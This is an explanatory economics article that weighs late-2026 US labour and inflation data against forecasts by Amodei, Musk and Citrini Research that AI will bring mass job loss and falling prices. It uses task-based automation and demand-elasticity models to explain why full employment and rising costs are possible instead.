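# Why the AI boom may bring full employment and rising costs instead of mass job loss and falling prices

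## The forecast of mass job loss and falling prices

Since 2025, several AI executives, investors and financial analysts have forecast that artificial intelligence will put large numbers of people out of work and push prices down. They reason that software able to do office work will cost less than the people who do it now, so firms will employ fewer people and charge less. Some predict only one of these outcomes, and others predict both. The forecasts are for unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent and an outright fall in the general price level.

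The US economy of late 2026 looks different from these forecasts. Unemployment stood at 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *THE EMPLOYMENT SITUATION* (2026). Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, and consumer prices in October were 3.8 per cent higher than a year before, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for inflation of 2 per cent. The forecasts could still prove right, since their outer dates run from 2028 to 2030, but these figures are a good reason to examine each step of the reasoning behind them.

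### Amodei on office jobs

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in fields such as finance, law and consulting. He said this could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. In one future he described, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year and the budget is balanced, but "20% of people don't have jobs". He gave no forecast for prices.

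The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which consists of everyone who has a job or is looking for one. In a town of 1,000 adults where 600 work, 25 are looking for work and 375 are doing neither, the labour force is 625 and the unemployment rate is 4.0 per cent. If ten of the 25 give up looking, the rate drops to 2.4 per cent, although nobody has found a job. Official US statistics count a person without work as unemployed only if they are available for a job and, in most cases, have actively looked for one in the previous four weeks. An office worker who loses a job to AI and stops looking, or takes a worse job, is therefore not counted as unemployed. This makes Amodei's range a very strong claim. In a labour force of 170.5 million, the November figure, 17 to 34 million people would be looking for work and not finding it, compared with 6.9 million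 now.

The range is Amodei's judgement, and he has given reasons for it but no calculation. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he repeated the forecast for entry-level jobs and agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. His emphasis has shifted since then. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, Amodei spoke in May 2026 of people doing ten times as much of the tenth of their jobs that was not automated, then returned in June to warnings of lasting job loss. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), also from June, is more cautious, saying that some displacement "may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology" and that its size is unknown. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, took a calmer view in July, doubting that AI would noticeably raise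 unemployment within the next twelve months (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Musk on prices

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, which is developing humanoid robots, made the best-known forecast about prices. He said on a podcast in November 2025 that AI and robotics "probably would cause significant deflation" (quoted in Fox Business, *Musk says AI and robotics are 'only' things that can solve massive*). He guessed that output would be growing faster than the money supply in "three years or less", or by late 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that he repeated the argument in June 2026.

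Deflation is a fall in the general price level. Disinflation is milder, with prices still rising but more slowly than before. Pringle (2025), in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*, noted that other commentators generally expect AI to bring disinflation at most.

Both words refer to prices in general, so a cheaper product is not enough to produce either. Suppose a household spends $1,500 a month on rent and $100 on software and tax advice. AI halves the cost of the software and advice, saving $50, while the rent rises by 6 per cent, adding $90. Software has become much cheaper compared with housing, which is a relative price change. But the household has also experienced inflation, because its total bill has risen by 2.5 per cent, from $1,600 to $1,640.

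The Federal Reserve's inflation target is based on the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which tracks the prices of what US households buy. Core inflation excludes food and energy because their prices are volatile. If petrol prices rise, PCE inflation rises at once, but core inflation rises only when businesses such as airlines and delivery firms charge more to cover their fuel. In October 2026 core inflation was 3.3 per cent, a three-year high, so energy alone cannot explain why inflation was above the target.

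Musk's argument rests on the money supply. Inflation, in his account, depends on how fast money grows compared with the output of goods and services. Economists write the relation as

M × V = P × Y

where M is the quantity of money, V is the number of times a year that the average dollar changes hands, P is the price level and Y is output. The left-hand side is total spending. If spending grows by 6 per cent a year and output by 2 per cent, prices rise by about 4 per cent. If output grows by 10 per cent and spending still grows by 6, prices fall by about 4 per cent, which is the kind of case Musk has in mind.

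The equation is true by definition, so the forecast depends on the assumption that spending will not keep up with output. Musk said that governments "won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output, but his own remedy gives reason to doubt this. According to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*, he wants the Treasury to "send money directly to the people" to fight deflation. Such payments would raise spending, so whether prices fall would depend on policy as well as on how much robots produce.

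A central bank can also raise or lower spending, mainly through the interest rate. A firm that borrows $1 million to build a warehouse pays $60,000 a year in interest at 6 per cent and $70,000 at 7 per cent. At the higher rate some firms decide not to build, so builders get fewer orders and are less able to raise prices. A lower rate has the opposite effect. Musk expects deflation to bring interest rates down to zero. In late November 2026 the Federal Reserve's rate was between 3.75 and 4.00 per cent, and investors expected an increase in December.

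### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research, a financial research firm founded by James van Geelen, combined the two halves of the forecast. *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), published in February with help from the investor Alap Shah, is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has just reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 index of large companies' shares is 38 per cent below its peak. Citrini calls this "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface, so the 10.2 per cent figure illustrates a mechanism and has no stated probability.

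In the memo, firms replace office workers with AI, their profits rise, and they put the savings into more AI. The people they laid off spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and cut staff too. Citrini saw "no natural brake" on this loop. Because the jobs at risk are well paid, a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. The fall in spending is delayed because people on high incomes can live on savings for two or three quarters. In this scenario, a recession begins in 2027, followed by defaults on loans to software companies, doubts about mortgages and the threat of a deflationary spiral.

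Low unemployment in late 2026 is partly consistent with this timetable, because the memo's headline rate does not jump until later. But the memo's figures for October 2026, fewer than 5.5 million job openings and about 1.7 unemployed people per opening, imply a little over 9 million unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.1 million in both September and October.

Citrini and Musk both forecast falling prices, but for different reasons. Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, government and foreign buyers. Aggregate supply is what the economy can produce. Suppose an economy makes 100 identical items a year and people spend $1,000 on them, so each costs $10. In Musk's case, machines raise output to 125 items while spending stays the same, so the price falls to $8 and people can buy more than before. In Citrini's case, layoffs cut spending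 to $800 while output stays at 100, so the price also falls to $8, but because customers are poorer. (In practice, firms would also cut production and staff.) If a construction boom instead lifts spending to $1,200 before output has grown, the price rises to $12.

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, disputed that spending would collapse. In the memo's own example, a company cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, which leaves $15 million as profit. Citadel Securities accepted that owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but wrote that such income "does not have zero spending velocity". Owners invest it, pay tax on it or spend it. A lasting slump therefore requires wages to fall without investment, government payments or exports making up the difference.

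Citadel Securities also objected that output cannot keep rising while demand collapses, because every dollar of output in the national accounts has a buyer. This objection works well against what Citrini called "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the accounts but never circulates. It is weaker against the later part of the scenario, where output itself shrinks, as it can in an ordinary recession without breaking any accounting rule. How much of the remaining $15 million people spend, and how soon, is an empirical question.

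In the memo, real wages (pay measured by what it can buy) also fall, but this can happen without mass unemployment. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that US hourly pay rose 3 per cent over the past year, while inflation was 3.7 per cent. Average pay had reached $38.10 an hour, but it would have needed to be about $38.36 to buy as much as a year earlier.

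### The argument in five premises

Put together, the forecast of mass job loss and falling prices needs five things to be true:

1. AI can do the work.
2. Firms adopt it fast and use it to cut staff.
3. The people who lose their jobs do not find others.
4. Firms' lower costs reach their customers' prices.
5. Nothing else raises spending faster than supply.

The premise about capability can be accepted, since AI systems now write software, review contracts and handle customer service. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Deutsche Bank asked AI if it’s true that AI will solve the*, reported that an Anthropic study of March 2026 put the share of tasks AI could in principle automate at 94 per cent in computer and mathematical work and 90 per cent in office and administrative work. The other four premises are disputed.

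Citadel Securities cited survey data showing stable daily use of generative AI for work, and argued that rapid automation would drive up the price of computing until human workers were cheaper for some tasks. The data are from before March 2026 and are quickly becoming outdated. Amodei accepts that some industries will be slow to adopt AI, but thinks the delays "merely buy us time". Even fast adoption need not mean fewer staff. A firm can use AI to do the same work with fewer people or to do more work with the same number, and Amodei expects both.

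Perhaps the deepest disagreement is over whether displaced workers find other jobs. History suggests that they do. Amodei himself notes that 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and that as machines took over farming, people moved to factories and later to offices. He expects a different result from AI because it can do a wider range of work. A farm machine could not do factory work, but AI may also be good at the new jobs that automation creates, which makes it "a general labor substitute for humans". McCrory responds that AI's abilities are uneven. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US government's classification, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors. The asset manager PIMCO also expects workers to move to tasks that AI cannot perform, though perhaps at lower pay.

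How much a fall in costs lowers prices depends on pass-through, the share of a change in firms' costs that reaches their customers. If AI cuts the cost of drafting a contract by $500 and the law firm lowers its fee by $100, pass-through is 20 per cent and the firm keeps the other $400. Competition raises pass-through, as when a corporate customer in the Citrini memo wins a 30 per cent discount from a software supplier by threatening to replace it with AI tools. Firms with market power can pass on less, and PIMCO sees a risk that the largest cloud and AI companies will be able to raise their margins.

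Spending on the AI buildout, meaning the construction and equipping of data centres, chip plants and power supply for AI, adds to demand immediately, whatever it later does for supply. Citadel Securities expects AI to lower inflation in the medium term but considers the investment inflationary in the near term. Economists at Deutsche Bank asked three AI models how AI would affect inflation within a year. All three gave the highest probability to a minimal effect, but each rated an increase in inflation as more likely than a meaningful fall (40 per cent to 5, 25 to 5 and 20 to 5), citing the investment boom. This is weak evidence because, as the bank's economists noted, the models learned from economists' writing and may be reproducing their hedging.

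### Job loss and falling prices as separate predictions

Mass job loss requires that AI can do the work, that firms cut staff and that the people affected find no other jobs, but prices need not fall. Unemployment and inflation can rise together if firms keep their savings as profit or if the AI buildout raises the price of chips and electricity.

Falling prices do not require lasting unemployment. Suppose AI halves the cost of bookkeeping, competition brings down fees, and the former bookkeepers find work in hospitals or on building sites. If this happens across enough of the economy and spending does not grow faster than output, the price level can fall while nearly everyone has a job. Musk's argument about money and output would then hold, but Amodei's unemployment figure would be wrong.

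In Citrini's scenario, mass job loss causes prices to fall because it reduces spending. This assumes that nothing replaces the lost spending. If a central bank cuts interest rates or a government sends people money, prices could remain stable even with many people out of work.

Workers can also lose ground when neither prediction comes true. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per head grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period Engels' pause. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported Allen's view that the US and British economies have been in another pause since the early 1970s, long before AI could have caused it.

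## Full employment and what the 2026 figures show

An unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent is evidence against the forecast of mass job loss if it means people who want work can find it. But the rate can also fall because people retire, leave the country or stop looking. In November 2026 the rate fell even though US employers cut 6,000 jobs, and economists disagreed about whether the economy was short of workers or weak.

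### What full employment means

Full employment means unemployment is about as low as it can stay without pushing inflation up. If unemployment falls further, firms have to raise pay to attract the few people still available, and they charge higher prices to cover the cost.

Unemployment is above zero even at full employment, because finding a job takes time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.1 million unemployed people in October. Of these, 3.2 million had lost a job or finished a temporary one, 0.8 million had quit, and 3.1 million were returning to the labour force or looking for a first job. About 2.2 million of the 7.1 million had been out of work for less than five weeks.

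An economy at full employment can have a low employment rate, which is the share of all adults who have a job. In a town of 1,000 adults where 700 are retired, 290 work and 10 are looking for work, the unemployment rate would be 3.3 per cent, yet only 29 per cent of adults would have a job. In the United States the employment rate was 59.3 per cent in October, and 105 million of the 112 million adults without a job were outside the labour force.

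Full employment also doesn't require strong hiring. Firms often hire fastest after a recession, when many people are still out of work. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argued in *Monetary Policy in a Slow (to No) Growth Labor Market* that a month of zero or negative job growth can be consistent with full employment when the labour force is barely growing. She recommended watching measures that adjust for the size of the labour force, such as the employment rate and the rates at which firms hire and workers quit.

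### The longer-run unemployment rate

To judge whether 4.0 per cent is full employment, economists compare it with the longer-run unemployment rate, the rate to which they expect unemployment to settle when the economy is neither overheated nor slack. Nobody can observe this rate directly. One way to infer it is from inflation:

change in inflation = b × (u* − u)

Here u is the actual unemployment rate, u* is the longer-run rate, and b is how strongly inflation responds to the gap between them. Suppose unemployment is 4.0 per cent, inflation rises from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent in a year, and b, estimated from past data, is 0.5. The gap is then 0.4 points (0.2 ÷ 0.5), and the longer-run rate is 4.4 per cent. But if higher oil prices caused the whole rise in inflation, there is no gap and the longer-run rate is 4.0 per cent.

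High inflation in 2026 is poor evidence that unemployment is too low. The Federal Reserve's staff attributed most of the past year's rise in inflation to tariffs, energy costs and technology prices, according to the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee September 15–16, 2026* (2026).

Another way to estimate the longer-run unemployment rate is to look at the make-up of the labour force. In October unemployment was 13.9 per cent among teenagers and 2.6 per cent among people aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree. As the labour force becomes older and better educated, the longer-run rate tends to fall, even if each group's rate stays the same.

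Federal Reserve officials' median estimate of the longer-run unemployment rate fell from about 5 per cent in 2015 to about 4.1 per cent at the end of 2019, after unemployment had dropped below their earlier estimates with little effect on inflation. The Congressional Budget Office puts the rate near 4.4 per cent, according to AllMind's *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth*, a machine-written summary of a Federal Reserve staff paper. If that is right, the country had about 630,000 fewer unemployed people in November than it would have at the longer-run rate. If the true rate is 4.0 per cent, the country had only just reached full employment. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) warned in May that lasting trends are especially hard to tell from the business cycle when the trends are changing quickly.

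### The November 2026 jobs report

The monthly jobs report combines two surveys. One collects the number of people on the payrolls of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. The other records who in about 60,000 households is working, looking for work or doing neither.

Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, after an average gain of 67,000 a month over the previous year, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. Private employers added 6,000 jobs, while government cut 12,000. Health care gained 17,000 jobs, manufacturing 13,000 and construction 8,000, but leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 and transport and warehousing 13,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also cut its estimates of job gains from 60,000 to 3,000 for September and from 165,000 to 144,000 for October, a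 combined reduction of 78,000.

These monthly figures are noisy. The Bureau treats a change in payrolls as statistically significant only if it is about 122,000 or more, so a loss of 6,000 is indistinguishable from no change. Even the 96,000 shortfall from the forecast could be sampling error. The Bureau first put September's figure at 29,000, then revised it to 60,000 and then to 3,000 within two months. The average for September to November, 47,000 a month, is a better guide.

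The household survey recorded the fall in unemployment. *‘Welcome to the new zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that 22,000 more people had jobs than in October and that the labour force had shrunk by 178,000. The number of unemployed people therefore fell by about 200,000. If the labour force had stayed the same size, the rate would still have been 4.1 per cent.

| | November 2025 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
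|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Unemployed people | 7.8 million | 7.1 million | 6.9 million |
| Labour force | about 171.5 million | 170.7 million | 170.5 million |
| Participation rate (labour force as a share of adults) | 62.5% | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Employment rate | 59.6% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Long-term unemployed, as a share of all unemployed | 24.3% | 27.6% | 28% |

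The table's participation, employment and long-term unemployment rates for 2025 come from WorldatWork, an association for human-resources professionals. Over the year, the labour force shrank by about 1 million and the number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, so the number of people with jobs hardly changed.

Part of the missing million may be a statistical correction. The household survey measures shares of the population, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics converts these to numbers of people using population estimates that it updates each January. Kolko explained in *Four takeaways from the new Census population estimates* that new Census Bureau figures set the population totals for 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in October that participation had changed little on net since January, which means much of the drop from 62.5 per cent came around the turn of the year,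 when the new figures took effect. An update that adds older people and removes working-age immigrants lowers participation even if nobody has left a job.

### How many jobs keep unemployment steady

Economists call the number of jobs that an economy must add each month to hold its unemployment rate steady break-even job growth. It depends on how fast the labour force is growing:

break-even job growth = (1 − u) × change in the labour force

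When the unemployment rate is 4.0 per cent and 100,000 people join the labour force, 96,000 of them must find work to keep the rate unchanged. If the labour force shrinks by 1 million a year, or 83,000 a month, the economy can lose 80,000 jobs a month while the rate stays at 4.0 per cent. In November, when the labour force fell by 178,000, employment could have fallen by about 171,000 without raising the rate.

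The labour force changes with the size of the adult population and the participation rate. The Bureau's estimate of the adult population rose by 128,000 in October, which adds about 79,000 people to the labour force at a participation rate of 61.8 per cent. If retirement lowers participation by a quarter of a point a year, it removes about 57,000 people a month. The labour force then grows by 22,000, and the economy needs 21,000 new jobs. It would need none if population growth were slightly slower or retirement slightly faster.

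For most of the past decade, the rule of thumb was 100,000 to 150,000 jobs a month, according to the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Current estimates are far lower, though they differ widely. Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, and Lichtenberg reported these:

| Source of estimate | Jobs needed per month |
|---|---|
| Kansas City Fed | 77,000 |
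| Oxford Economics | 50,000 |
| Bank of America | 20,000 |
| Brookings Institution and American Enterprise Institute | 20,000 |
| Federal Reserve Board staff | 5,000 |
| Dallas Fed (average, August to December 2025) | −3,000 |

The recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is too low to hold unemployment steady by the Kansas City Fed's estimate, but more than enough by the Dallas Fed's. Unemployment fell from 4.2 per cent in September to 4.0 per cent in November, which weakly supports the lower estimates of the job growth needed. The support is weak because the unemployment rate comes from a different survey than the job figures, with its own errors. Wolfers found only one other quarter since 2000 in which unemployment fell while job growth was this weak.

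Murray and Vidangos (2026) concluded in *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth*, the Federal Reserve staff paper behind the 5,000 estimate, that job losses are now almost as likely as gains in any given month. According to Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026), they added that a monthly loss of 100,000 jobs would not be unusual in 2026. A fall of 6,000 is well within that range, so on its own it is almost no evidence about AI. Murray and Vidangos also noted that when the labour force stops growing, the economy's productive capacity can grow only if productivity rises.

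### Why the workforce stopped growing

Ageing has slowed the growth of the labour force for decades. According to Daly, the labour force often grew by more than 2 per cent a year in the 1970s, when baby boomers and large numbers of women were entering work, and by 0.6 to 1.2 per cent a year from the 1990s to the 2010s. The boomers are now retiring. The San Francisco Fed's *Immigration and Changes in Labor Force Demographics* showed that since 2012 too few native-born Americans have turned 16 to replace the people who age out of the working population or die. Immigration, historically about 1 million people a year on an age-adjusted basis, made up the difference.

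In 2025 that inflow collapsed. *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026* (Edelberg, Veuger and Watson, 2026) estimates that between 10,000 and 295,000 more people left the country than entered it. It points to far fewer arrivals and to tougher enforcement, which led to both removals and voluntary departures. The Dallas Fed used immigration court records to estimate unauthorized immigration alone, and found that departures had exceeded arrivals since February 2025. It estimated a net loss of 548,000 people for the year, compared with the Congressional Budget Office's 365,000 (Fortune, 2026).

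Uncertainty in these numbers could explain much of the disagreement about break-even job growth. Kolko noted that the Congressional Budget Office estimated a net gain of 408,000 people from all migration in 2025, because it assumed fewer deportations and departures than Edelberg and her colleagues did. That is 703,000 more people than the bottom of their range, or about 59,000 more a month. If two thirds of them would have been working or looking for work, the choice of estimate changes break-even job growth by almost 40,000 a month.

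Other people have left the labour force but stayed in the country. This group matters most for the forecast of mass job loss, because it could include displaced workers who have given up looking. In October, 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job, including 448,000 who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. Neither number had changed much from September. Counting the 448,000 as unemployed would raise October's official rate from 4.1 to 4.4 per cent, and counting all 6.0 million would raise it to 7.4 per cent. Amodei's forecast, which uses the official measure, starts at 10 per cent.

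A harsher calculation assumes that the entire fall in participation since November 2025 came from people who lost their jobs and gave up looking for work. If participation had stayed at 62.5 per cent, the labour force would have been about 1.9 million larger in November. Counting all of those people as unemployed gives an unemployment rate of 5.1 per cent. This almost certainly overstates the effect, because it does not account for retirement or the January update.

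Few people aged 25 to 54 are students or retired, so their employment rate is a useful measure here. Employ America's *Estimating implied breakeven nonfarm payroll growth using the household survey* put it at 80.7 per cent in March 2026, the same as the 2024 average. If many people had been giving up on work, the rate should have fallen. It may have changed since March.

### A shortage of workers or a weak economy

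Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong", according to Rainey. He thinks the economy is at or near full employment and cannot create many jobs because most people who want to work already have one. Bill Adams, chief US economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, expects unemployment to fall below 4 per cent in 2027 if job growth stays on trend. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called the same report "shockingly weak". Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, likewise wrote that unemployment had fallen for the wrong reasons, as workers left the labour force. Both sides accept that the labour force is shrinking but disagree about whether firms want more workers than they can find.

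If firms are short of workers, vacancies should be plentiful. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee July 28–29, 2026* (2026) report that some members of the committee, which sets US interest rates, saw modest increases in job openings as a sign of a slightly stronger labour market. That fits Weinberg's view, though a modest increase in openings is far from a general shortage of workers. In the spring, the Indeed Hiring Lab had described workers who were staying in their jobs because the chance of finding a better one had disappeared.

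Layoffs are very low. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) that the four-week average of claims for unemployment benefits in October was at "the lowest level in generations". This is strong evidence against mass layoffs, whether caused by AI or anything else. It does less to settle the dispute between Weinberg and Long, because firms may keep their staff whether they cannot find workers or are waiting for business to improve. Claims also leave out most people who are looking for a first job or returning to work after time away, who usually do not qualify for benefits.

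The job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who find work in a given month, is more useful. It should be high in an economy short of workers, but a few committee members described it as low in July, which supports Long.

People who had been out of work for at least 27 weeks made up 28 per cent of the unemployed in November, up from 24.3 per cent a year earlier. Their share rose because the number of people unemployed for shorter periods fell. The number of long-term unemployed was about 1.9 million on both dates, so a year of falling unemployment has not reduced it. If employers were desperate for staff, they would probably have hired more of these people.

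Pay growth of 3.0 per cent, the slowest since May 2021, is also evidence against a general shortage of workers. The evidence supports Weinberg on the level of unemployment and Long on the difficulty of finding a job. Unemployment can be low when firms hire so little because the supply of workers is growing slowly, but this does not mean that firms are competing hard for available workers.

### Low hiring, low firing and AI

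In July, Federal Reserve committee members likewise judged that the supply of and demand for workers were in balance, and that unemployment was near most estimates of its longer-run rate. Several observed that fears of widespread AI layoffs "had not materialized to date". A few thought AI had so far had a limited net effect on employment, because it had displaced some workers while the AI buildout had created jobs for others. In September the Fed's staff saw "some signs of gradual tightening", and in October Warsh said that job gains had kept pace with the workforce. These judgements all came before the November report.

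The July minutes also described a labour market with little hiring or firing, and several members thought AI was one reason. Firms were unsure what the technology would do and expected to become more productive, so they were slow to take people on or let them go.

A simple formula shows how this can leave unemployment low while making life harder for people without a job. If the labour force is stable, unemployment settles at

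u = s / (s + f)

where s is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find a job. If s is 1 per cent and f is 24 per cent, unemployment is 4.0 per cent and the average spell without work lasts about four months. If both shares halve, to 0.5 and 12 per cent, unemployment is still 4.0 per cent, but the average spell lasts more than eight months.

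AI could therefore keep people out of work without causing layoffs. When an accountant retires, a firm can give the work to an AI system instead of hiring a replacement. Nobody loses a job or claims benefits, but the person who would have been hired, perhaps a recent graduate, is still looking. This lowers f in the formula. With s at 0.5 per cent, a fall in f from 12 to 8 per cent would raise unemployment to 5.9 per cent. For unemployment to reach 10 per cent, the bottom of Amodei's range, f would have to fall to 4.5 per cent, unless layoffs rose as well.

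## Why automating tasks need not reduce total employment

Automating a task doesn't necessarily reduce employment, so mass job loss can't be forecast just from the tasks that AI can do. An occupation combines many tasks, as radiology combines reading scans with other work, and AI can take over one of them while employment in the occupation grows. Total employment covers all occupations, so it can stay the same even when one of them shrinks.

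Radiology is the best-known example. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. AI is now widespread in medical imaging, but demand for radiologists has risen and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* AI has taken over part of radiologists' central task, reading images, but they also check the images against a patient's history, decide how urgent the case is and sign the report. An ageing population explains part of the demand, so this is not evidence that AI created jobs for radiologists.

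### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard model of how automation affects workers. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses it to interpret changes in US employment, and *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives a fuller version.

In the model, firms produce output by completing many tasks, and they give each task to labour or capital, whichever does it more cheaply. Capital includes software as well as machines. Suppose a bank clerk earns $40 an hour and checks four loan applications an hour, so each check costs $10. The clerk keeps the task if software costs $12 per check, but the bank automates it if the software's price falls to $6.

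The bank now needs fewer hours from clerks, which is the displacement effect. But loans cost less to make. If the bank charges less and lends more, it needs more people for tasks it has not automated, such as meeting borrowers. Customers who save money on loans can also spend more on other things. Together, these changes are the productivity effect. Later, firms may create new tasks for people, such as auditing the software's decisions. Advances in radiography, for example, made radiology a major occupation.

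In the simplest version of the model, the change in demand for a group of workers is roughly

change in labour demand = y − d + n − λ × w

where y is the percentage growth in output, d is the percentage of the group's tasks that machines take over, n is the percentage of new tasks the group gains, and w is the percentage change in its real wage. The Greek letter λ (lambda) measures how strongly firms respond to the wage, and Acemoglu and colleagues use an estimate of 0.5. In words, demand for labour rises with output and new tasks, and falls with displacement and higher wages. (The formula omits a correction for the total number of tasks.)

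Suppose AI takes over 10 per cent of clerks' tasks, output grows by 4 per cent and new tasks add 3 per cent to their work. At the old wage, firms want 3 per cent fewer hours from clerks. A 6 per cent pay cut would raise demand for their hours by 3 per cent and keep all the clerks in work. If pay cannot fall, clerks lose 3 per cent of their hours. If output grew by 8 per cent instead, firms would want more hours from clerks even at the old wage.

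The basic model assumes that everyone who wants work has it, so displacement lowers wages instead of employment. It therefore cannot prove that displaced people will find jobs, but it helps identify what that would require.

Mediocre automation can be worse for workers than very good automation. If a clerk costs $10 per check and software costs $9.90, the bank still replaces the clerk but saves only 10 cents, so customers gain almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. Software that costs 10 cents per check displaces the same clerk but saves $9.90, which someone can spend on other people's work. More capable AI can therefore be better for employment, as long as people still do some tasks better or more cheaply than AI does.

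Acemoglu and colleagues tested the model on 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the US. Between 1980 and 2016, when a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12 per cent relative to other groups and its hours worked per person fell 8.2 per cent. When a group gained 10 per cent more new tasks, its relative wages rose 8.5 per cent and its hours rose 26 per cent. This is strong evidence that automation hurts the workers whose tasks it takes over. But comparisons between groups can't show whether total employment fell, because they leave out any gain that all the groups shared.

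### How much more people buy when prices fall

Whether automation shrinks an occupation depends largely on how much more customers buy when the price falls. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage increase in the quantity sold for each 1 per cent fall in price. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, built a simple model around it:

p = w / A and L = D(p) / A

Here p is the price, w is the wage, A is output per worker, D(p) is the quantity customers buy at that price, and L is employment. If output per worker doubles and the wage stays the same, competition halves the price. Employment is then multiplied by 2^(elasticity of demand − 1).

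Suppose 100 tax preparers each complete 10 returns a week at $200 per return. With AI, each completes 20 and the price falls to $100.

| Price elasticity | Returns sold per week | Tax preparers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 |

The same technology reduces employment by 29% when the elasticity is 0.5 and increases it by 41% when the elasticity is 1.5.

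These figures assume that customers get the whole saving. If the price falls only to $150, an elasticity of 1.5 leaves 77 preparers employed instead of 141. Within an occupation, the falling prices in the forecast would therefore limit the job losses it also predicts, because customers buy more as prices fall.

Bessen's rough estimates for three US industries show how much elasticity can change:

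| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

When cloth was expensive, people bought it only for the uses they valued most, such as a first set of clothes. As it became cheaper, they bought more clothes, then curtains. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Eventually people had most of the cloth they wanted, and sales no longer kept up with rising productivity. The US industry that weaves cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused some of the decline.

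Office work probably includes both kinds of market. Many people who would like a lawyer cannot afford one, so people might buy much more legal advice if it cost less. But a company needs only one payroll run a month, however little it costs. Bessen noted that employment of paralegals increased as lawyers adopted software that searches documents for evidence, which suggests that demand for some legal work is elastic.

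The White House Council of Economic Advisers may be closer to the payroll case. Jason Furman, who used to run it, estimated in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its 35 people did under him. Output per person would then be about 3.5 times as high. To keep all 35 posts, the White House would have to want 3.5 times as much economic analysis or give the staff other work. The estimate is Furman's personal judgement, and he acknowledged that reactions to an earlier version, including from former colleagues, were generally negative.

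Demand elasticity affects employment only while the occupation still needs people. If AI does every task in preparing a tax return, selling more returns creates no work for tax preparers. Bessen found that complete automation had been very rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operators had disappeared largely because of automation by 2010. In 2019, he expected AI to follow this pattern for another ten or twenty years because, he wrote, it still "fails miserably" at many tasks. AI now does many more of those tasks, so the historical record is weaker evidence than it was then.

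### Why the remaining tasks become more valuable

When machines make some steps of a job cheaper or more reliable, the steps that still need a person usually become more valuable. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, explained this using economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which the whole product fails if any one step fails. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

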